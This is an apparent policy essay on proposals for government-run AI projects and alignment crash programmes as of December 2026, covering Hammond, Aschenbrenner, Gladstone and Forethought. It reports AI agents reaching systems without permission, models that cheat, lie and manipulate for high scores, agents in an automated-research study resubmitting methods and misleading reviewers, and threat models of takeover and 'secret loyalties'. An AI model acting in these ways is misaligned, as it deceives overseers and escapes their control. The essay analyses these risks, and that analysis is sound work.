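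The San Francisco Project could take three forms. The first is a single air-gapped facility for researchers and their computers, which resembles Hammond's plan. The second is large grants to university laboratories, much as McGinnis had proposed. The third is cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment, and McGinnis's objection to prizes applies here too. The grants and prizes would advance AI capabilities less than Hammond's training runs, but they would also reveal less about models that nobody has built yet, which Hammond most wanted to understand.

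Hammond conceded that his project might leap straight to the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears, but he was willing to take that chance. He wanted to test the "hard takeoff" hypothesis, that an AI could very quickly improve itself far beyond human ability, in controlled conditions where researchers might "catch an unfriendly AI in the act". If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believe, he added, then either "we're … dead anyway" or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting AI development down.

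The "dead anyway" part of this reply assumes that AGI will arrive whatever the government does, which Hammond believed, barring a worldwide crackdown that he considered implausible. But the date also matters, because alignment might be very hard and still solvable with another five or ten years of work. A project that runs three years ahead of the market gives three years' warning only by creating the dangerous model three years sooner. The warning is worth that risk if the model stays contained, but the trade is terrible if it gets out.

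Hammond's reply depends on containment. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems they had no permission to enter. This supports his view that developers should test powerful models in much more secure places than they do now. It gives less support to the idea that a government facility could contain a model much more capable than today's agents. Even with an air gap, people go in and out, and researchers have to read what the model writes and act on some of it. Employees of the participating companies would also work on red projects and return to their employers knowing which methods had worked, even if every copy of the weights stayed behind.

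The other half of the reply, that the project might supply grounds for a shutdown, has been partly tested. Christiano, whose experiments Hammond wanted the government to run, later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. Christiano, at least, no longer considers the evidence speculative. Most of it came from companies' ordinary models, without a state project to build more advanced ones, and it has not led the government to shut anything down for good.

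Hammond could point to one case where a real model prompted officials to act when predictions had not. Early in 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Mythos but would not release it generally because of its hacking abilities. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that people had forecast such abilities for years and that Mythos was about what one would expect from its size and training compute. But the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary urgently convened the heads of banks only after the announcement. Some people still doubted Anthropic's claims, and they might have found the same result harder to dismiss if it had come from a government laboratory with nothing to sell.

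Christiano also reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A test in a secure facility could therefore falsely reassure officials, who might then let companies train a model that should have been blocked. Hammond makes a much better case for secure testing than for training larger models before companies do. A government could require companies to train and test their own largest models in secure facilities, which would give some warning without creating dangerous models sooner.

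### Can the government do it, and can it force companies to?

Hammond thought established industries would capture AI regulation and turn it towards matters such as music royalties, so he wanted a project "standing firmly outside the usual regulatory process". It is not obvious why a project inside the Department of Energy would escape the same pressures, which the Manhattan Project avoided partly through wartime secrecy.

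Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and does not oppose American leadership in AI, raises two practical difficulties for any state-run project. He says that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and he doubts that a "Manhattan Project" could employ them. He also doubts that taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would agree to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on public ones. Ball is criticising full nationalisation, which Hammond did not propose, but the point about staff applies directly to Hammond's top-secret red sites. A facility that turned away half of the best researchers would repeat Vannevar Bush's exclusion of foreign-born scientists on a much larger scale.

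The government has the better claim on security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that China's Communist Party has penetrated every frontier laboratory, though outsiders can hardly check this. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin still thought it "entirely possible" that China was stealing American weights, as he wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He suggested that Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train anything more powerful. This would deal with theft without government data centres, if companies can fix it.

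Hammond wrote that companies "should be compelled to cooperate" but named no law that would do it. The government showed in 2026 that it can compel an AI company. Its action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, but it used export controls because they were the strongest instrument available, according to Leicht in *The Moonshot* (2026), and it cut off American allies almost by accident.

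That episode can be used to argue for or against Hammond's project. With rules like his, written in advance, a company would at least know what it must do and which models the government may stop. But Leicht describes an executive that acts on personal loyalties and with little thought for long-run consequences, and Hammond's project would have given that same executive control over all of the most powerful training runs. Some of Hammond's aims require less power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to get much better at understanding and responding to automated AI research, and they reject any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

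### What became of the proposal by December 2026

The government never set up Hammond's project, and people increasingly used its name for efforts that weren't mainly about safety. By October 2024 people were asking for a Manhattan Project either to advance AI or to constrain it, as Poneman noted in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024). Some tried to combine the two aims. The *Las Vegas Review-Journal* commentary *How Trump can make AI safe* endorses the US-China Commission's project on condition that it prioritize alignment as well as capabilities. The Department of Energy, Hammond's first choice to host his project, later called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project," but its purpose was to win the AI race, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*.

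Of Hammond's proposals, coordination came closest to happening. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. The blogger thezvi, in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, welcomes the accord as "nonzero Actual Progress". The commitments are voluntary, though, and apply to each company separately, whereas Hammond wanted rivals to show the government their plans and accept common rules. The accord also does not say what standard an evaluator should apply.

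There is no public record of a federal air-gapped data centre for frontier training, and companies still train their models in facilities they own or rent. A White House statement, carried in Russian in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, says the government has announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. That is on the scale Hammond wanted, enough for 25 GPT-4s at his price. But the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up discoveries in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing, not to make AI safe.

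Compulsory joint research on safety has not happened either. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions are adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, half of Hammond's upper estimate of the cost of training GPT-4 once. House Democrats and Republican leaders were unenthusiastic about it. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could now win the 60 Senate votes it needs, but doubts Congress could override a veto.

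Progress on the testbeds has been modest. Hammond wanted to build on the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics computing power, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot of it in January 2024. The pilot offers researchers computing time, data and access to models, but it does not require companies to open the internals of their best models to outsiders, which was the point of Hammond's version.

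The government turned to companies for its own AI and became dependent on them in the way Hammond had warned about. In 2024 the Defense Department contracted with Anthropic to use its model Claude in classified work. As Ball explains in Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the contract restricted use for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without any human involvement. The department later tried to renegotiate these limits. When Anthropic refused to concede the two main ones, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes an interview in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, complained of being "dependent on this one provider". A government with its own model would have avoided this dispute, but it would also have had no supplier to object to the surveillance, a drawback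 of Hammond's hedge against corporate power that he did not discuss.

Hammond has since moved on to other questions. Before the 2024 election he discussed the case for Trump on AI grounds in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* (2024). In November 2026 he announced that the think tank programme he directs would rename its AI work "Super Intelligence Policy". The change follows an executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hammond uses the term more narrowly than the order does, for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* he writes that frontier models already qualify. In 2023 he had used "superintelligence" for something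 much further off, with "unfathomable power". He does not mention his Manhattan Project in the announcement, but he does warn that untested agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties". His plan for state-trained models could reduce that risk if the state's own developers were trustworthy.

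## Whether alignment research can be run as a crash programme

Hammond assumed that alignment research would go faster with more money and staff. A short proposal that circulated online in 2022, a year before his, rested on the same assumption. It called for an alignment institute on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would employ hundreds or thousands of researchers and engineers full-time and give them as much computing power as the top AI companies have. The institute would offer competitive salaries to people who worked on AI capabilities, partly to draw them away from those companies. The proposal did not include a budget. One reader liked the idea but passed on advice that the Manhattan Project might be the wrong comparison, because people associate it closely with offensive weapons.

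A more serious objection is that money and urgency may not buy alignment at all.

### The bomb had a test

By 1942 physicists understood nuclear fission well enough to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Engineers at Oak Ridge could measure how much uranium-235 each plant produced, so Groves could see which enrichment methods were working long before he had a bomb. The first test explosion showed that implosion worked.

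Alignment researchers have no agreed specification. Yudkowsky and McGinnis, for example, both wrote about "friendly AI" but meant quite different things by it. Researchers can pick a narrower goal, but they still lack a final test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers only whether a new model is "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely test this directly by putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internals, and must judge how much these reveal about its behaviour in the world.

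People often misjudge such things. In most sciences this does limited damage, because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. But an alignment team that wrongly clears a dangerous model might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

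This is a stronger argument against urgency than against money, since a government could pay for slow, careful work. But a deadline rewards whoever first produces a convincing safety assessment, and officials who had spent tens of billions of dollars on a programme would be eager to believe it.

### Parallel bets

A supporter of a crash programme could reply that Groves didn't know which method would work either, so he paid for several. A government could fund interpretability, mathematical proofs of safety and new training methods at the same time. That would partly answer Yudkowsky's old worry that a review board would impose its mistakes on a whole field.

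Hedging works less well if the approaches share a flaw. Suppose five independent safety checks each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Real checks probably fall in between, since researchers share methods and biases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an assessor who misjudges the overlap could be catastrophically overconfident even if every individual result is correct.

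Someone also has to decide which approaches to continue. Groves could compare the output of his plants, but the head of an alignment programme would have to compare research directions, a task on which Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgement systematically flawed. Few people have had much practice at it because the field is so young, and a large hierarchy would magnify the errors of those at the top.

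Supporters have a stronger case for interpretability. As Hammond argued, it takes a great deal of labour and access to the internals of large models, and a government can supply both. But AI may soon do much of this work, as well as much of the work in other kinds of alignment research.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

The best evidence on whether alignment research can be run as a crash programme comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

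Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and shared the score with the other agents. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

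The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. That mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only one. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

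Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always held under Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The two groups worked under very different conditions:

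| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | 10 | 7 |
| Methods tried | roughly 150 per failure | 30 in total |
| Time allowed | up to 48 hours per run | up to 8 hours each |
| Could revise after seeing a score | yes | no |
| Cost per hour | about $4 per agent, before training costs | $150 per person |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and because the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have done better. The size of the agents' lead on deception depends heavily on what is compared. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average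 and six human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

Even with these cautions, the study weakens part of the objection. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, so a shortage of people to direct research may not matter much for problems like these. Early agreement on one approach also did little visible harm. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. But on jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents switched techniques when another scored better, so scoring can help correct a bad early choice.

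A Manhattan Project would be unnecessary for failures that researchers can already measure. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one human could earn in eight hours. That figure excludes the training runs and the considerable work of building good benchmarks. A large budget might help more with failures that appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, since researchers would need many long, expensive runs to study them.

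### Problems without a score

The study's first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. Humans had already decided which failures mattered and how to score them. The experiment did not cover research without a clear score, such as how people could supervise an AI that has more knowledge than they do, or how to discover information a model has but does not report. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

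Anthropic's researchers also tried something closer to what an AI company would need. They had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on Petri, the audit that also supplied the final score, whereas in the main experiment Petri had been an independent check.

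The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the attempts produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that future agents might.

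Cheating would be harder to catch in research that has no score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could mislead people. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. An automated programme would use each generation of agents to help judge whether the next is safe, so one undetected error could carry over into later generations.

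A crash programme would presumably employ very large teams, and working in teams might add to the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises another study, in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this, and chose to focus on measurable failures partly because research on them is safer to automate. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, a programme that pushed equally hard on both, as McGinnis's grants were meant to do, could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know how to control.

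### What governments have funded

Governments have so far funded alignment research mainly through grants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it, so companies are helping to fund research into the risks of their own products.

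UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a funding programme that received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 of them. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system that checks hypotheses and has little tendency to act on its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of training more predictable. These are a reasonable range of approaches to pursue in parallel, and the number of applications suggests that the field could use more money. It is too early to judge the results.

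Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a larger, £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the aim as using AI agents to produce software and control systems that are mathematically guaranteed to work correctly. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning this required, but David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help because frontier models were improving so quickly.

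ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems and concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity. One of its teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain. This work may prove useful, but it offers little guidance on how to align a frontier model.

ARIA's change of course is evidence that a public programme need not stick with its first approach. But ARIA also moved towards a problem with a clear test of success, because a small trusted program can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. Somebody still has to decide what the software should do, and there is no agreement on that for a general-purpose AI.

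The nearest American equivalent is AI Forge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced in June 2026. It covers interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to deliberate attack, and draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that companies neglect many problems important to national security because work on them has no immediate commercial use. Granted AI (2026), a company that helps researchers find grants, reports that the programme would make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million and lasting up to a year.

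The two British programmes total £86 million, or about $115 million, including private contributions. That is about 0.4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, estimated at roughly $30 billion in recent dollars. Most of the bomb money went on factories, so Los Alamos is a fairer comparison. Its share would be about $1 billion today, nearly nine times the British total. American grants would add to the British figure, but at the sizes Granted AI reports, reaching $1 billion would take hundreds of them.

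Britain announced much more money in October 2026, but mostly for purposes other than alignment research. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a package of about £600 million, largely to defend against health and security threats from AI. It includes an extra £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also tests models before release, so probably only part of the extra money will go to alignment research. Even if all of it did, Britain's total for alignment would be less than 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. These programmes are far too small to show whether a crash programme for alignment would succeed.

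They are much closer to McGinnis's modest, peer-reviewed grants, which he wanted the government to expand if they worked. UK AISI planned a second round of Alignment Project grants for summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

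## Aschenbrenner's government superintelligence project and the objection from concentrated power

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the United States to move its best AI researchers to a secure site to work for the national security state, whereas Britain's alignment grants left researchers in their universities and companies.

Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence by 2030. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the government would never leave such a technology to start-ups, and he called the programme that would take over from them "The Project". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), noted that he was also an AI investor,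 so he stood to gain if others shared his expectations.

Hammond wanted the state to build dangerous models to learn how to control them, whereas Aschenbrenner's Project would build superintelligence to have it before China does, working on control along the way.

### Forecast and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His scenario begins with frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems unaided. In 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre. Scientists, executives and officials agree that an "intelligence explosion" is near, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. The leading companies then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress appropriates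 trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents. In early March 2020 many American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the American uranium committee at first ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Both cases show that a slow government can suddenly spend a great deal, but they are weaker evidence about what it will do with the money. Congress did not merge the drug companies in 2020, and the country was already at war when Roosevelt approved the bomb.

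Aschenbrenner recommends the Project as well as predicting it. One part of the chapter is titled "Why The Project is the only way", and he describes the Project as the only sane option. He also argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. That argument depends entirely on the project being inevitable. If the government might never merge the companies, urging it to prepare for a merger makes one more likely, so anyone urging this has to show that the merger would be good.

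### Why he thought companies could not do it

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. The armed forces would have to replace it within a few years, and would first need AI to defend against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases and drone swarms that could destroy American nuclear weapons on the ground. Whoever nominally owned the AI would therefore be doing defence work. This is a good argument for close cooperation with the Pentagon, but it doesn't show that AI companies need to merge, since Lockheed Martin cooperates closely with the Pentagon while remaining separate from its competitors.

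Aschenbrenner puts more weight on the chain of command. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could quite plausibly overthrow the government. The company's employees couldn't stop it, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He doesn't trust the companies' special governance structures either, writing that they "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. The armed forces, by contrast, could already seize power if they wanted to, but a centuries-old system of laws, courts and customs restrains them, including the custom that generals refuse illegal orders.

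Aschenbrenner considers the risk of model weights being stolen almost enough by itself to justify the Project. If China's Ministry of State Security made stealing them its top priority, he thinks a private company probably couldn't stop it. Under the Project, the government would guard the data centres. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material and would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Without such protection, China could copy a superintelligence built in the US, and any care the American developers had taken over safety would no longer matter.

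Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that competition could push every company to rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a merged project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to slow down. He imagines officials deciding whether to postpone a training run by three months because the alignment tests look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulators would be too slow to make such decisions, and he compares the task to fighting a war. He admits that he is "not confident" a government would do it competently.

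Finally, the state would have to protect the data centres from sabotage or attack and stop hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence to develop weapons. It would also have to bring in allies and offer to share the benefits with other countries. Companies can't do most of this, but a government could do much of it while several companies kept building the models.

### A merger by contract

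Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies, the cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, so the Project would not have to literally nationalise any company. He compares this to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. He notes that private companies would still have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence. Companies could sell civilian applications once the initial danger had passed, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers to build the 707 airliner.

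Congress would have to approve the funding. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the Vice President did not know about, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the superintelligence project's key officials. Senate confirmation is almost the only specific check in the chapter. It lets senators reject a bad director beforehand but gives them little control once the work has started. Aschenbrenner complains that hardly anyone has tried to work out how such a project would be organised or restrained, but he doesn't try to do so himself.

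### The forecast by December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted the alarm about AI better than he predicted the response to it. AI agents broke into outside systems on their own in July 2026, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had already frightened officials. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". It also cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development.

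In Congress, too, the people most alarmed wanted less AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Aschenbrenner had assumed that officials who took superintelligence seriously would want to build it first, but some have concluded from much the same evidence that it should not be built.

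The government did become a larger customer of AI companies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, reports that the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. By May 2026, according to the brief, the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than a thousandth of a trillion dollars. AI developers have also pledged $2.4 billion of computing power to the government's Genesis Mission, Townhall reports.

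The leading companies have stayed separate. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is nearly three times the Manhattan Project's cost in recent dollars. A company that can raise this much from investors has little need of money from Congress, which was supposed to help pull the laboratories into a single project.

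The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But "some form of government AGI project" is vague enough that a few more defence contracts might seem to fulfil it. If it means the project described in the rest of the chapter, with a merged laboratory, a secure site and a computing cluster funded by Congress, there was little public sign of it at the end of 2026. He also forecast espionage, writing in June 2024 that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and nobody can tell from public evidence whether he was right.

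### Gladstone's case for a secure project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI tried to work out what securing such a project would take. They spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders. They also took former special forces operators to look at the security of existing data centres.

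One of the Harrises' main worries is hardware. American data centres depend on key components from Chinese factories, and China could tamper with many of these for spying or sabotage. Companies in Taiwan make most of the AI chips. Moving production to the United States would take years, so a national project that started now with existing parts might install Chinese spyware in its secure facilities. The Harrises think the project could reduce this risk, at some cost, and should go ahead anyway.

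The Harrises also worry about insiders. A large share of researchers at frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Harrises write that China's government recruits people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including American citizens. Chinese agencies can spy on American companies, which American agencies are not allowed to do, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. National security professionals told the Harrises that China might watch until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, then steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory and finish the work itself.

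The evidence for these claims is uneven. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted cloud data. These cases show that spies target American technology companies and sometimes succeed, but none involves the weights of a frontier model. The Harrises rely on unnamed laboratory insiders for the much stronger claim that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. An unnamed researcher also supplied the joke that his own company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Other passages in the report are blacked out.

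The sources have good reasons to stay anonymous. One former researcher told the Harrises that laboratories try to crack down on staff they suspect of talking to the government. But the anonymity means readers can't tell how many people support a given claim, or whether any of them saw a theft or only heard about one. The Harrises include one disagreement with their view that most executives underestimate foreign espionage. A former OpenAI researcher, who stresses that he is only guessing, suspects the company's leaders understand the danger and don't care, because they would lose the race if they slowed down to fix security and would face only a minor penalty for neglecting it. If he is right, better briefings for executives would achieve little, and the government would have to impose security rules with real penalties.

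Even if every claim about theft is true, the claims don't show that the companies should merge. The Harrises themselves recommend steps that the government could take without a full national project. Their two main worries would also apply to a state facility, which would buy its hardware from the same factories and recruit from the same small group of people. It could refuse to employ Chinese nationals, but it would then lose much of the talent that made the project worthwhile.

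### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, is the most careful attempt to work out how the world would change if Western countries had a single AGI project instead of several. The answer is unclear on most points.

| Issue | How a merger could help | How a merger could disappoint |
|---|---|---|
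| Racing among Western companies | There would be no rival Western project | Teams inside the project might still race, and regulation could have slowed separate companies |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause | China might pool its own chips, while bureaucracy and weaker innovation slowed the Americans |
| Theft of model weights | The project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help | It would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project has more people and buildings to guard |
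| Concentrated power | Rules could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models | Nobody else would have the skill and the motive to expose abuses |

The second row is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that a project with a clear lead would use some of that lead for safety. Forethought accepts that a larger lead would make pausing easier. But if the government has merged the companies to beat China, officials may find it harder to justify a pause, however far ahead they are. A merger would also remove some of the safety benefits of competition, because rival companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

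Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It would combine resources that are now divided among several companies. With no competitors, it would have much less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, since those companies would all have to deal with the same president.

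In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. The project would make it easier for the group to keep the most advanced systems to itself. It would also make it less risky for the group to build in "secret loyalties", where an AI appears to serve the public but covertly obeys a particular person, because few people outside the project would know enough to detect them.

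Such a coup would also undo the protection Aschenbrenner relies on. Generals can stop a president by refusing an illegal order because the president needs soldiers to carry it out. But Aschenbrenner expects that billions of superintelligent agents will soon run the economy and the armed forces. If those agents obey whoever commands them, generals lose most of their power to stop a president by refusing. He recognizes this problem in a company, where the chief executive no longer needs employees, but doesn't apply it to the government.

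How much this matters depends partly on how likely one thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent but acknowledges that many people put it higher. Suppose a merger cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and raised the risk of dictatorship by five percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by only two points, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 50 per cent, roughly Christiano's figure for the case where developers build AI as fast as they can, the merger lowers it by ten points and reduces the overall danger. Forethought doubts that a merger would significantly reduce takeover risk, but people who are more worried about alignment could reasonably use the same analysis to reach a different conclusion.

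Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable, including the argument that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. If revenue is $500 billion and training costs $200 billion, each project would take in $250 billion and make $50 billion. This calculation probably makes competition look a little too easy, because rivals also cut their prices, which shrinks the revenue they share. Still, high costs could leave two or three projects instead of one.

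Another argument is that the leading project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this with outside oversight, or by making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Selling weights would conflict with the effort to prevent theft, since every sale would create another copy to guard.

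Aschenbrenner is very probably right that the government will involve itself deeply in AGI for reasons of national security. The strongest point in Forethought's favour is that the government can do so through contracts and partnerships with several companies, the approach it had taken up to December 2026.

### Safeguards inside a single project

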